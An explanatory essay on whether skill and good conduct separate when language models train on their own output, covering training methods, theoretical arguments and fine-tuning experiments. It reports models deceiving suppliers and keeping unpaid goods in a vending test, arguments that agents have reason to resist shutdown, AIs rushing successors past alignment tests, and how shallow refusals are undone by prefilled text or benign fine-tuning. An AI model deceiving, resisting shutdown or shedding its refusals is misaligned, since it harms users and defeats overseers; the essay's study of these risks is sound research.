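# Whether Capability and Alignment Improve Together When AI Models Train Themselves

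## How models train on their own output, and what counts as capability and alignment

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, its developers train it further to be an assistant that answers questions, writes software and declines some requests. Post-training long depended on people, who wrote example answers or ranked the model's attempts. Their work is expensive, and it gets harder to do well as models approach the skill of the people checking them. Developers have therefore given more of this work to the models, which can write practice problems, attempt them and mark the results.

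*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human annotation and repeats, with the output of each round feeding the next. Other models or software tests may take part, as long as no person has to step in.

Machines can check a proof or a program far more easily than they can check good conduct. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) argue in *SIGMA* that this difference creates a growing risk that repeated self-training will raise a model's skill while its adherence to norms lags behind. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and much of the difficulty is deciding what evidence would answer it.

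### One turn of the loop

Take a model that practises school mathematics. One turn of a self-improvement loop goes roughly like this:

1. Obtain tasks. Developers may supply problems with known answers, or problems alone, or nothing at all, in which case the model writes the problems too.
2. Sample answers. The model attempts each problem several times. It picks each word partly at random, so the attempts differ.
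3. Score the attempts, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer.
4. Select. The developers' program keeps the best attempts, or pairs a good one with a bad one, or keeps everything with its score attached.
5. Update the model on what remains.
6. Repeat, with the updated model producing the next batch.

The last step distinguishes a loop from other ways of training a model on its own output. Yang and colleagues classify methods such as Self-Instruct separately because the model writes and filters a training set once and is then updated once. In a loop, the training data change as the model changes. If the scoring misses a wrong answer, the update makes similar answers more likely in the next batch. Likewise, if the model reaches correct answers by a shortcut that the scoring cannot detect, each round reinforces the shortcut.

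### How the update works

The training method depends largely on the form of the score. A score that only sorts attempts into "keep" and "discard" leads to supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the kept answers more probable. This method doesn't use the discarded attempts, so the model gets examples to copy but no direct signal about what to avoid.

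Preference training uses pairs. The common version, direct preference optimization or DPO, takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and maximises

log σ( β × [ log p(preferred)/p₀(preferred) − log p(rejected)/p₀(rejected) ] )

p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen earlier copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to the reference. Suppose the reference gave each answer a probability of 2%, and the model in training now gives them 4% and 1%. The bracket is then log 2 − log ½, or log 4, and training increases it further.

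In reinforcement learning, each answer the model produces receives a numerical reward. The model keeps producing answers during training, and the updates make those that earned more than expected more likely. One widely used algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Another, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with those of the model's other answers to the same prompt.

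A model under this pressure can drift into odd text that happens to score well. To hold it back, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

objective = average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀), where KL(p ‖ p₀) = average over the model's answers of log p(answer)/p₀(answer)

If the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. At 99% it is about 0.64. With no change it is zero.

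The penalty can help preserve norms as well as fluency, but it is a weak safeguard. It depends on how far the model moves from the reference, regardless of direction, so losing a refusal can incur the same penalty as gaining a method in algebra. Training programs also compute it on the training prompts. A mathematics loop never samples a request for help with a poison, so the penalty does not reflect a change in how the model would respond to one. The reference may also change. In Yang and colleagues' general algorithm, the DPO reference is the model at the start of the current round, so ten rounds that each stay close to the previous one can still produce a model far from the original.

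### Where the score comes from, and what changes

Some loops have no score or other check on whether the model's answers improve. In self-distillation, the model answers with extra text in its prompt and is then trained to answer the same way without that text. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used extra text as slight as "I like Owls". The updated model becomes the teacher for the next round.

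In other loops the model judges its own answers, either by grading them, as self-rewarding models do, or by taking a majority vote among its samples. These methods work without an answer key, but the scores also reflect the model's blind spots. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour their own outputs and that self-rewarding training amplifies this tendency.

A mechanical check is harder to game. The reward depends on whether an answer matches a reference or code passes a test, as in the reasoning method STaR and in much self-play, where one copy of a model sets problems for another. But the check covers only what it was designed to test, so a test suite for a sorting program does not measure honesty.

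The remaining kind of loop scores answers against a document of written norms, which developers call a Model Spec or a constitution. Zhang and colleagues had a model write moral dilemmas based on a Model Spec, along with a marking scheme for each, and then grade its own answers against both the scheme and the Spec. The Spec sets the standard, but the model still does the grading, so if it misreads the Spec, the error can enter the reward.

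The training methods above change a model's weights. In other loops, an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can rewrite its stored memory, instructions or tools while the weights stay fixed. A developer can read a memory file and delete a bad entry, but cannot remove a bad behavior from the weights this way. However, no reference model or KL penalty limits the agent's changes.

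### Skill and conduct

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test of how well models run a business, illustrates the difference between capability and alignment. A model operates a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol started with $500 and finished with an average of $14,428 over six runs. It also kept goods that it had not paid for. Stocking and pricing the machine took capability, while keeping the goods was a failure of alignment because it broke an ordinary business norm, yet both can raise the score. A low score doesn't indicate honesty either, since Claude Opus 5.5 averaged only $9,235 and also deceived its suppliers.

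No model was trained in that test, but a training loop that used the bank balance as its reward would reinforce not paying for stock as well as clever pricing. Yang and colleagues find that all but a few of the methods they survey likewise reward the final output and ignore the steps that led to it.

Capability is how well a model performs a task when it tries to, measured against an outside standard such as a correct answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the field has not agreed on a definition. The phrase "when it tries to" matters because models do not always perform at their best. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, wrote worse code than it could when the prompt contained subtle bugs. Asking for correct code helped only a little. The paper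 treats a failure as one of alignment if the model can do what the user wants, can distinguish that situation from one where the user wants something else, and still does the wrong thing. If the model cannot do the task, the failure is one of capability.

The kind of alignment that loop experiments can test is how closely a model's behaviour follows the norms its developers intended, including when a task rewards breaking them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that any such target can represent human values, which conflict and change over time. His narrower argument, that the target must be fixed before anyone sees the result, is hard to dispute. Otherwise, almost any bad outcome can be called "unintended" afterwards, and "misalignment" comes to mean failure in general. Developers' norms meet this requirement if they are written down beforehand,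 but a model could still score well by following bad norms.

Many papers mean something else by "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three uses of the word: doing what people ask reliably, avoiding harm to society, and not pursuing goals that could end in an AI takeover. Under the first, a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible, so every gain in capability is by definition a gain in alignment.

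Other studies measure a mix of capability and alignment. For *No More, No Less* (2026), Mavali, Pape and colleagues took command-line tasks, removed a necessary detail from the instructions, and hid it in a file beside an irrelevant order. Their "task alignment" score multiplies how often a model succeeds with the hidden detail by how often it ignores the irrelevant order. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks and scored 23% on task alignment, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% and scored 72%, so two models of nearly equal skill can behave very differently. However, one of the two rates in the score is a success rate, which better skill would raise, and following a harmless stray order is very different from cheating a supplier. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) reports that fourteen models had all mastered a shopping task but differed almost threefold in how well they worked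 out what the user wanted. Working that out is also partly a skill.

### Possible outcomes, and what would show a cause

With separate scores for capability and alignment, a loop can end in several ways.

| Capability | Alignment | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The two gains go together, at least on the norms tested. |
| Rises | Stays flat | Training added skill and left conduct alone. A more capable model may do more damage at the same rate of breaches. |
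| Rises | Falls | The two separate in the full sense: the model got better at tasks and worse at keeping to norms. |
| Falls | Falls | The model has degraded generally, which is no evidence of a trade-off. |
| Stays flat | Falls | Norms eroded without any gain in skill. |
| Stays flat | Rises | Conduct improved at no cost in skill, the usual aim of a loop scored against written norms. |

A single combined score would hide the differences between these cases. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguards on self-improvement, gives the hypothetical example of a system that becomes 10% better at writing code and 15% less truthful, and argues that it has not meaningfully improved. A "flat" result also needs careful interpretation, because a small test can miss a real change.

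Ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce alignment, so even a clear fall in alignment after a self-training loop does not show that the loop caused it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two open models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, became easier to provoke into harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless datasets of mathematics, sentence classification and code. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) calls such losses "a structural property of fine-tuning itself".

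A causal finding therefore requires at least three things. First, the study must score the model's capability and alignment before and after training under the same test conditions, because extra search or revision when the model answers can raise the score of an unchanged model. The alignment tests should include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Second, the study must run several rounds and score each one, because a drop that appears after the first round and never grows looks more like a one-time effect of fine-tuning. Third, it needs a control model trained on the same prompts, with the same settings and number of updates, but on answers from a fixed source, such as people or a frozen copy of the original model.

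Abdel Sadek and colleagues come close to this standard. They repeated their runs with three random seeds. With the cue "Excellent", the share of harmful requests that one model carried out rose from 31% to 97%, while its mathematics and instruction-following held up. They chose the checkpoint with the highest misalignment scores, so the 97% is close to a peak. The same procedure with the cue "Do not help with my request" left that share unchanged or lowered it. This comparison rules out further training alone as the explanation and suggests that the cue caused the rise. Showing that the repetition matters would require comparing a teacher that updates every round with one frozen at the start.

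Zhang and colleagues also measured both capability and alignment. After supervised fine-tuning, their model's score for carrying out harmful tasks fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100, and its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 85.2% to 82.0%. Their main controls used the same training settings on simpler prompts that the model had also written, so they test whether carefully built dilemmas work better than simpler prompts when both are self-generated. In the main experiment, the model wrote its tasks only once, before training began, so the result cannot show whether a second round of dilemmas from the improved model would add to the gain or undo it.

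## What theory says about whether the two gains separate

A well-run experiment shows what one training loop did to one model. Expecting the same result from other loops requires an explanation of why it happened, and researchers have not agreed on one. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that they lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor. Researchers have long debated informally whether skill or good conduct carries over more reliably to new situations. They also have a few theorems about simplified loops, though these prove less than the papers' titles suggest.

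### What corrects a mistaken value?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known argument for separation in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some AI system will eventually become very good at fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection led our ancestors to leave more descendants by giving them hunger and a sex drive, long before anyone could reason about descendants. Once people could, they did not make reproduction their overriding goal, and they even invented condoms to prevent it.

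Soares explains the asymmetry with the image of an "attractor well". Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies them all, so systems that start in different places develop the same competence. But competence doesn't determine what a system uses it for, and nothing comparably strong pulls that use towards what its developers want. Competence can even work against their preferences. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown has to persist despite the agent's own reasoning.

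Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the point in terms of feedback, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Yudkowsky argued that "reality hits back" when an AI holds a false belief, because its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. A goal that produces good behaviour on every test case but bad behaviour elsewhere causes no such failure, so nothing corrects it.

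A loop that rewards only correct answers has this asymmetry built in. But Soares's argument is hard to read as a prediction that a small model will behave worse after practising school mathematics, because he has in mind a level of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He also notes that recursive self-improvement is only one way the turn could happen. He concedes that his view is hard to test, since people have already seen most of the early evidence he would expect, and those who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

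Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), thinks Soares has the asymmetry backwards. He starts from a remark in a paper on training with human feedback that the reward model, which scores answers, usually handles new cases better than the model that writes the answers. Developers often make a reward model by adding one small layer to a language model, and this works without much effort, which suggests to him that judging answers is easier than writing them. Language models have also read so much human argument about right and wrong that they judge ethical situations about as well as people do. When unsure, a judge can safely assume that an unfamiliar outcome is bad, but an agent still has to find an action that works. Millidge also notes that checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one, and that small children know what they want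 long before they can get it.

The comparison with proofs is the weakest of these. Proofs are easy to check because the rules are complete and every step is written down. Showing that a program has no security holes can be harder than writing it. Deciding whether a plan will turn out well for everyone it affects looks more like a security review than checking a proof.

Much of the rest is compatible with what Soares wrote. He expected models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and said in advance that this would not reassure him, because knowing what people value is different from being moved by it. Millidge's evidence mostly concerns whether models know what people value. The difference matters in a training loop because a model's sound judgement of conduct can affect its training only if some part of the loop uses that judgement. Even then, a warning from Millidge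 closely fits self-improvement. A policy (the model that produces the answers) may find weak spots in a reward model if it trains directly against the reward model without constraint and has much greater capacity. He regards such a gap in capacity as typical of current systems.

A related argument for optimism draws on the record of technical progress. The "supervising AIs improving AIs" agenda, which Quintin Pope wrote up from work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, divides improvements into better algorithms and better data. Better algorithms have so far been roughly neutral as to values. For example, if developers replaced attention, the mechanism most language models use to relate words to one another, with the newer Hyena operator, they could presumably still train the result on human feedback after some tedious tuning. But the examples are modest, and we can infer little from them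 about a change large enough to produce a different kind of system.

Pope's group is more worried about data, which is what self-training changes. They describe a model that cleans its own training set by deleting text it finds "factually implausible". If the model starts with a slight prejudice against some group of people, it will delete favourable statements about that group a little too often. The next model will learn from what remains and delete more. Any mild preference, belief or habit of style could grow in the same way. They also worry about semantic drift, in which a model's words gradually stop meaning what people mean by them. This would make the model's behaviour harder to check and steer. The agenda therefore supports only the half of the optimistic case that concerns architecture, which the self-training loops in question don't change.

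Byrnes tries to reconcile the two camps. He considers evolution a poor model of AI training, so he instead imagines a designer, "Ev", who builds humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in the Africa of the time, and returns today. Ev gave humans a taste for sweet things so that they would eat well, and she returns to find ice cream. She also gave them a hunger drive, and she finds people taking Ozempic to suppress it. Humans had kept generating ideas, selecting the ones that held up and building on them, which created choices that Ev had never tested. They could learn from the world which ideas were true, but not which were good. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace read the same history more optimistically, pointing out that people still have children and have not died out.

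Byrnes thinks the optimists picture an AI that people supervise at nearly every step and that can ask when it is unsure, while the pessimists picture one that keeps discovering new options unattended. He ends up mostly pessimistic. By this distinction, a loop that trains a model on a fixed set of mathematics problems runs unattended but gives it few new options for action, while a loop in which agents invent their own tasks and tools is much closer to Ev's predicament.

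### Would an AI hold back its own successors?

*Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December, doubts that anyone can count on the difficulty of alignment to stop AIs from building successors. It grants that, as some people hope, an AI might find it as hard to pass on its goals as humans do, and so slow its research until it could do better or refuse to build a successor at all. But machine values might be "wider" than human ones, much as robots can work across a range of temperatures that people could not stand. People would find a future dreadful if it had almost everything they care about but lacked one thing. An AI that minded such differences less could accept a successor that only roughly shared its goals.

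Competition could push an AI to keep improving itself even if it did mind the risk of a flawed successor. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* tells a story in which an AI discovers that its rivals are experimenting recklessly with successors. It calculates that it will fall behind permanently unless it releases its own within two hours, so it runs a shortened version of its alignment tests. Conitzer analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game, because another party faces the same choice. Both parties may prefer that everyone wait, but may still go ahead if each fears coming second more than it fears a flawed successor.

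An AI that delays further training because its successor might not share its goals is protecting its own goals. If those goals are bad, people gain little more than time. The comforting argument about delay also applies only to an AI that controls whether further training takes place. In a loop where developers' code starts each round, the model doesn't make that decision.

### What one round of training does to safety

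Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, replace the argument about generalisation with a calculation. They study reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward and a KL penalty, and they model each response in two steps. The model first takes a "path", a general way of going about the answer, and then fills in the words. For a given prompt, every path has a fixed chance of succeeding at the task and a fixed chance of producing a safe response. Under these assumptions they can write down the model that training would reach if it maximised reward minus penalty exactly:

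new p(path) = p₀(path) × exp(success/β) / Z

Here p₀ and β have the same meaning as in the KL penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each path the model already uses by a weight, w = exp(success/β), that grows with the path's success rate, and adds no new paths. A small β makes the weights very unequal.

The effect on safety follows in a line of algebra:

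change in safety = Cov(safety, w) / average of w

Both quantities on the right refer to the reference model. The covariance is the average of the product of safety and weight, minus the product of their averages. It is positive if safer paths tend to be more successful and negative if they tend to be less successful. Cho and colleagues state the result as an upper limit on the size of the change, but under their assumptions it is exact, so it also gives the direction.

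If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, their covariance is zero, and safety does not change as success rises. This is the zero-drift result behind the paper's title. It holds over repeated rounds because multiplying by weights that depend only on success leaves the two independent. Zero covariance at one value of β, without independence, does not guarantee that safety will stay the same in later rounds.

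For cases where independence fails, Cho and colleagues prove a second limit:

size of the change in safety ≤ √χ², where χ² = average over p₀ of (new p/p₀ − 1)²

The chi-squared divergence χ² also measures how far the new model has moved from the reference. Safety is a share between 0 and 1, so the limit is uninformative once χ² reaches 1.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has two ways of handling a task. Path A succeeds 50% of the time and is always safe. Path B succeeds 90% of the time but is safe only 20% of the time. The model starts out taking path A in 80% of cases, so it succeeds 58% of the time and is safe 84% of the time. With β = 0.2, path A gets a weight of exp(2.5), about 12, and path B gets exp(4.5), about 90. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 9.7 for A and 18.0 for B, so after training the model takes path A only 35% of the time. Its success rate rises to 76%,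 and its safety rate falls to 48%.

The covariance formula gives the same fall of 36 points. The chi-squared limit is 1.12, which permits any change in safety. Multiplying √χ² by the standard deviation of safety in the reference model, here 0.32, tightens the limit, and with only two paths the result is exactly 36 points. But to use this tighter limit, a developer would have to know how safety varies across the model's paths.

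If the developers repeat the round with the original model still as the reference, exact optimisation gives the same answer, and the model stays at 76% and 48%. If they reset the reference to the latest model before each round, as Yang and colleagues' general algorithm does, each round multiplies the odds of path B relative to path A by 7.4.

| Rounds completed | Takes path A | Success | Safety |
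|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 58% | 84% |
| 1 | 35% | 76% | 48% |
| 2 | 7% | 87% | 25% |
| 3 | 1% | 90% | 21% |

As long as each path's success rate stays fixed, the weights from successive rounds multiply, so k rounds with penalty strength β have the same effect as one round with strength β/k. Ten rounds, for example, are equivalent to one round with a tenth of the penalty. A limit proved for one round therefore doesn't bound the total change over many rounds. In the long run, the model settles on whichever available path succeeds most often, and it is as safe as that path. β determines only how many rounds this takes.

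Early rounds can also look harmless. If the model in the illustration instead starts on path B only 1% of the time, safety begins at 99% and falls to 94% after one round, 72% after two and 36% after three. A developer who tested only the first update would see a small loss and might well accept it. Real training would not follow these figures exactly, because it stops short of the optimum and a path's success rate changes as the model gets better at it. But the calculation does show that a small drop in safety after one round is weak evidence about how far safety will fall over ten.

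The result depends on the sign of the covariance, which a verifiable reward does not determine. The weighting formula holds for other rewards too. Cho and colleagues argue that well-designed checks make independence plausible, and that seems fair for arithmetic, where a correct derivation is no more dangerous than a wrong one. But when the model's task is to act on the world, the covariance could be negative from the start, for instance in a loop that rewarded the bank balance in the vending-machine test. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned. He nevertheless argues that enough reinforcement learning on outcomes, in tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, will select for misaligned agents, because acquiring resources and power helps with so many such tasks. The covariance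 can equally be positive. If careful, honest work succeeds more often than cutting corners, the same formula implies that the model becomes safer with every round.

### Prompts that never appear in training

Cho and colleagues prove their results one prompt at a time, but the usual worry about a mathematics loop is how it affects prompts outside the loop, such as requests for help with a crime. They suggest that independence holds when the check gives "reward zero outside the targeted tasks". Every path on a harmful request would then receive zero reward and have the same weight, exp(0) = 1, so the best model would answer exactly as the reference model does.

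That reasoning works if the harmful request is among the training prompts, because the penalty then discourages any change in how the model answers it. Training on school mathematics never includes that request, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies to the answer. Two models that solve every training problem identically would score the same even if only one of them refused to help with poisons, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

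The choice depends on how the weights are shared. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a derivation more likely also shifts its responses to other prompts, by amounts that can't be determined from the reward. *Unforgotten Safety* found that this spillover does happen in supervised fine-tuning. Whether it also happens with verifiable rewards is an empirical question, and the support for a reassuring answer comes from Cho and colleagues' experiments, in which safety held up, rather than from their theorems. The theory does suggest that, as a precaution, developers could mix harmful requests into the loop with a reward of zero and compute the penalty on them too, so that the proof would cover at least those requests. They would still need to keep the original model as the reference for those requests, or small errors could build up from round to round.

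### The claimed trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot continuously improve itself, remain isolated from human input and keep its safety constant. It can have at most two of the three. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. The paper's subtitle speaks of "anthropic safety", meaning safety by human standards, and has nothing to do with the company Anthropic.)

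The argument represents the human standard as an ideal probability distribution over all possible texts, and measures a system's safety by the KL divergence between that ideal and the distribution of texts the system produces. A system is isolated if, given its present state, its next state does not depend further on the ideal. The agents generate text, perhaps filter it by their own criteria, and train on the result.

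A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then applies. A photocopy of a photocopy cannot hold more detail about the original page than the first copy did. In the same way, the information that an isolated system carries about the human standard can never rise from one round to the next:

information about the standard at round t+1 ≤ information about the standard at round t

Wang and colleagues conclude that safety inevitably decays, but the inequality doesn't prove this, because it allows the information to stay level forever. The inequality also uses mutual information, which is defined between two uncertain things. If the human standard is one fixed distribution, the mutual information is zero in every round and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. To make the inequality meaningful, one has to assume a range of possible standards and ask how much one can learn from the system about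 which is the real one.

The larger difficulty is that nothing in the proof is specific to safety. Every step still holds if the distribution of correct mathematical answers replaces the human standard, so an isolated system could never gain information about mathematics either. If a system could not improve without gaining information, self-training in isolation could not raise capability at all, and the trilemma would reduce to the claim that isolated systems do not get better at anything.

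AI systems can become more capable without new information from outside. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics. The chess program AlphaZero became stronger by playing against itself, given only the rules. In both cases the starting point already determined the answers, but finding them took work. Mutual information doesn't measure that work, because it counts everything that could be inferred with unlimited computing power. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of conduct. It would show full information about the norms even in a model that reliably did the opposite of what they require. A model that knew the norms but followed them half the time could also become much better behaved without learning anything new.

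An asymmetry does appear if the system is isolated from one standard but not from another. Suppose a test suite checks the agents' code in every round and no one checks their honesty. The system's information about which programs work can then increase, while its information about honesty cannot. This is a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's "reality hits back" argument. The asymmetry comes from what the loop checks, so it would also hold if the training data came from people.

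Wang and colleagues rely more on another argument, about sampling. Behaviour that is rare in a system's output may be missing from the next training set. If some kind of response makes up one in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none. They assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing, the update reduces its probability by some fraction. It follows that rare but safe behaviour tends to fade, either because unsafe output replaces it or because the system settles on a narrower range of safe output.

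The shrinkage is an assumption, and a debatable one for language models, because training on one kind of text can strengthen or weaken a model's behavior on another. It also applies to rare skills as much as to rare refusals. But it suggests a plausible reason the two gains could separate. A model training itself on mathematics generates and trains on mathematics in every round, while its output may never include a refusal. The per-prompt theorems do not settle what happens in this case.

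The definition of safety is also a problem here, because it covers factual accuracy and penalises a loss of variety among safe answers. Suppose the human standard gives equal probability to two harmless ways of declining a harmful request. A model that always declines, but uses one of the two wordings 99% of the time, has a divergence of 1.61. A model that splits its refusals evenly but helps with the request one time in ten has a divergence of 0.11. By this measure, the model that always declines is about 15 times further from safety than the one that sometimes does harm. A proof that the divergence grows therefore does not prove that the model behaves worse. Wang and colleagues also ran two small systems for 20 rounds and found more successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and less truthful answers, but such tests cannot show whether capability rose at the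 same time.

As a remedy, they propose placing an outside checker between the agents' output and the next update. They compare it to Maxwell's demon, the imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The checker could be a set of fixed rules or a group of human reviewers. Either would end the system's isolation, because its next state would depend on the human standard through the checker's decisions, and the inequality would no longer apply.

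How much the checker helps depends on what it knows and what it can do. A keyword filter can convey no more about human norms than its list of keywords contains. Any filter can delete harmful answers from the training set, but it cannot supply the refusals that the system failed to produce, which is the problem described in the sampling argument. Wang and colleagues also suggest adding outside data, which could supply them. A written Model Spec that the loop can read but not alter falls between a filter and outside data. As long as the spec remains part of the system, the information it contains about the norms stays available, though the model may still misread it or give it little weight.

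### What the guarantee for self-rewarding training guarantees

The most optimistic theorem concerns models that grade their own work. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers "theoretical guarantees for iterative alignment" and proves that the process becomes stable over many rounds, even from a poor start. This result depends on how the paper defines the reward for an answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to that answer. Answers the model was already likely to give therefore receive higher rewards.

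When the reward is a log-probability, the weight exp(reward/β) in the weighting formula equals the old probability raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1 and the reference resets every round, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. It says "yes" 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two, and 96% after three. If the right answer is "no", its accuracy falls from 40% to 4%.

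Fu and colleagues' main theorem is fully consistent with that outcome. It limits the share of prompts on which the final model lacks confidence, meaning that it gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that share is at most of the order of

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

T is the number of rounds and n is the number of samples in each. κ₀ describes the starting model and is the average of one divided by the probability of the model's most probable answer, so a model that always gives that answer a probability of one in four has a κ₀ of 4. The model's lowest confidence on any prompt in any round is c, and γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between its most probable answer and the next most probable. No quantity in the formula refers to a correct answer, a human preference or a norm. Fu and colleagues acknowledge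 part of this when they write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They describe the later rounds as efficient statistical learning, but the theorem measures those rounds, too, by the model's confidence in its own answers.

They argue that repetition helps because the term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a hesitant starting model stops mattering. They prove that a single update, by contrast, can fail badly if the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many answers. This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a hesitant start continues to weaken the guarantee through c. By definition c covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that remains. The theorem also assumes that confidence never drops below c in any round,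 which is much of what a stability theorem should establish.

Self-rewarding can still work if the model's favourite answer is usually right, because making the model more confident then raises its accuracy. Similarly, if the model usually follows its developers' norms, the same process makes it follow them more consistently. A model that refuses a certain kind of harmful request 60% of the time would come to refuse it nearly always, but one that refuses it 40% of the time would come to carry it out nearly always, with the same guarantee. Practical systems often have the model grade answers against written instructions instead of using raw probabilities. These grades can bring in knowledge that the model's first answers did not reflect, but Fu and colleagues' proof does not cover them, and how far a judge's approval departs from the truth has to be measured.

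## Experiments that repeat training on a model's own output

A loop without a task score is the simplest place to look for an effect of repetition. Nothing in it rewards skill or misconduct, so if the model's norms change, the cause is either the repetition or further training of any kind. A single round of ordinary fine-tuning can change a model a great deal, so one first needs to know its effect to tell the two causes apart.

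### Ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer almost any request. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used sets of harmless instructions and answers, also made the models refuse less often, though the effect was smaller.

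Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a larger effect in newer models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, which takes only about 25 weight updates. The share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose from 6% to 75%. Two other copies, which had received extra training in refusal, started at 0% and rose to 86% and 60% after training on the same 100 examples.

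Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of skill as mild, which is fair for Qwen2.5 7B. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 74% to 70% while its harmful compliance rose from 7% to 64%. But Llama's score on the same test fell from 69% to 55%, so both its skill and its safety got much worse. Part of the damage came from the intensity of the training. When Guo and colleagues instead used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, Llama's harmful compliance was 2% after 100 examples and it kept its skills. After 5,000 examples, its harmful compliance had reached 45% even with LoRA.

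No model in these experiments trained on its own output, so losses like these are the baseline against which to judge a loop.

### Why refusals are easy to dislodge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how much a refusal depends on its opening. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time. When the researchers began the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. A model can therefore pass a safety test even if safety training has changed little more than the first few words of its answers.

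Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models token by token along harmful answers and found that most of the difference was at the start. When they supplied the first words of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful compliance rose from near zero to more than 50% as the supplied text got longer.

Suppose a model responds to harmful requests by opening with a refusal 95% of the time, and helps in 80% of the remaining cases. It then carries out 4% of harmful requests. If later training reduces refusing openings to 50% and changes nothing else, the model carries out 40%.

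Reinforcement learning does not readily close this gap, because it scores only text the model itself writes. A model that always opens with a refusal never produces a half-finished harmful answer, so it never learns to stop partway through one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier words, and argues that safety training should teach it to recover at any point in an answer.

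A model that has lost its refusals this way can still recognise harm. Guo and colleagues found that the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer in the fine-tuned Llama, but the signal for complying grew faster. They then copied the last layer's internal state at the first word of the answer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take sound as input, where harmless training suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm in place.

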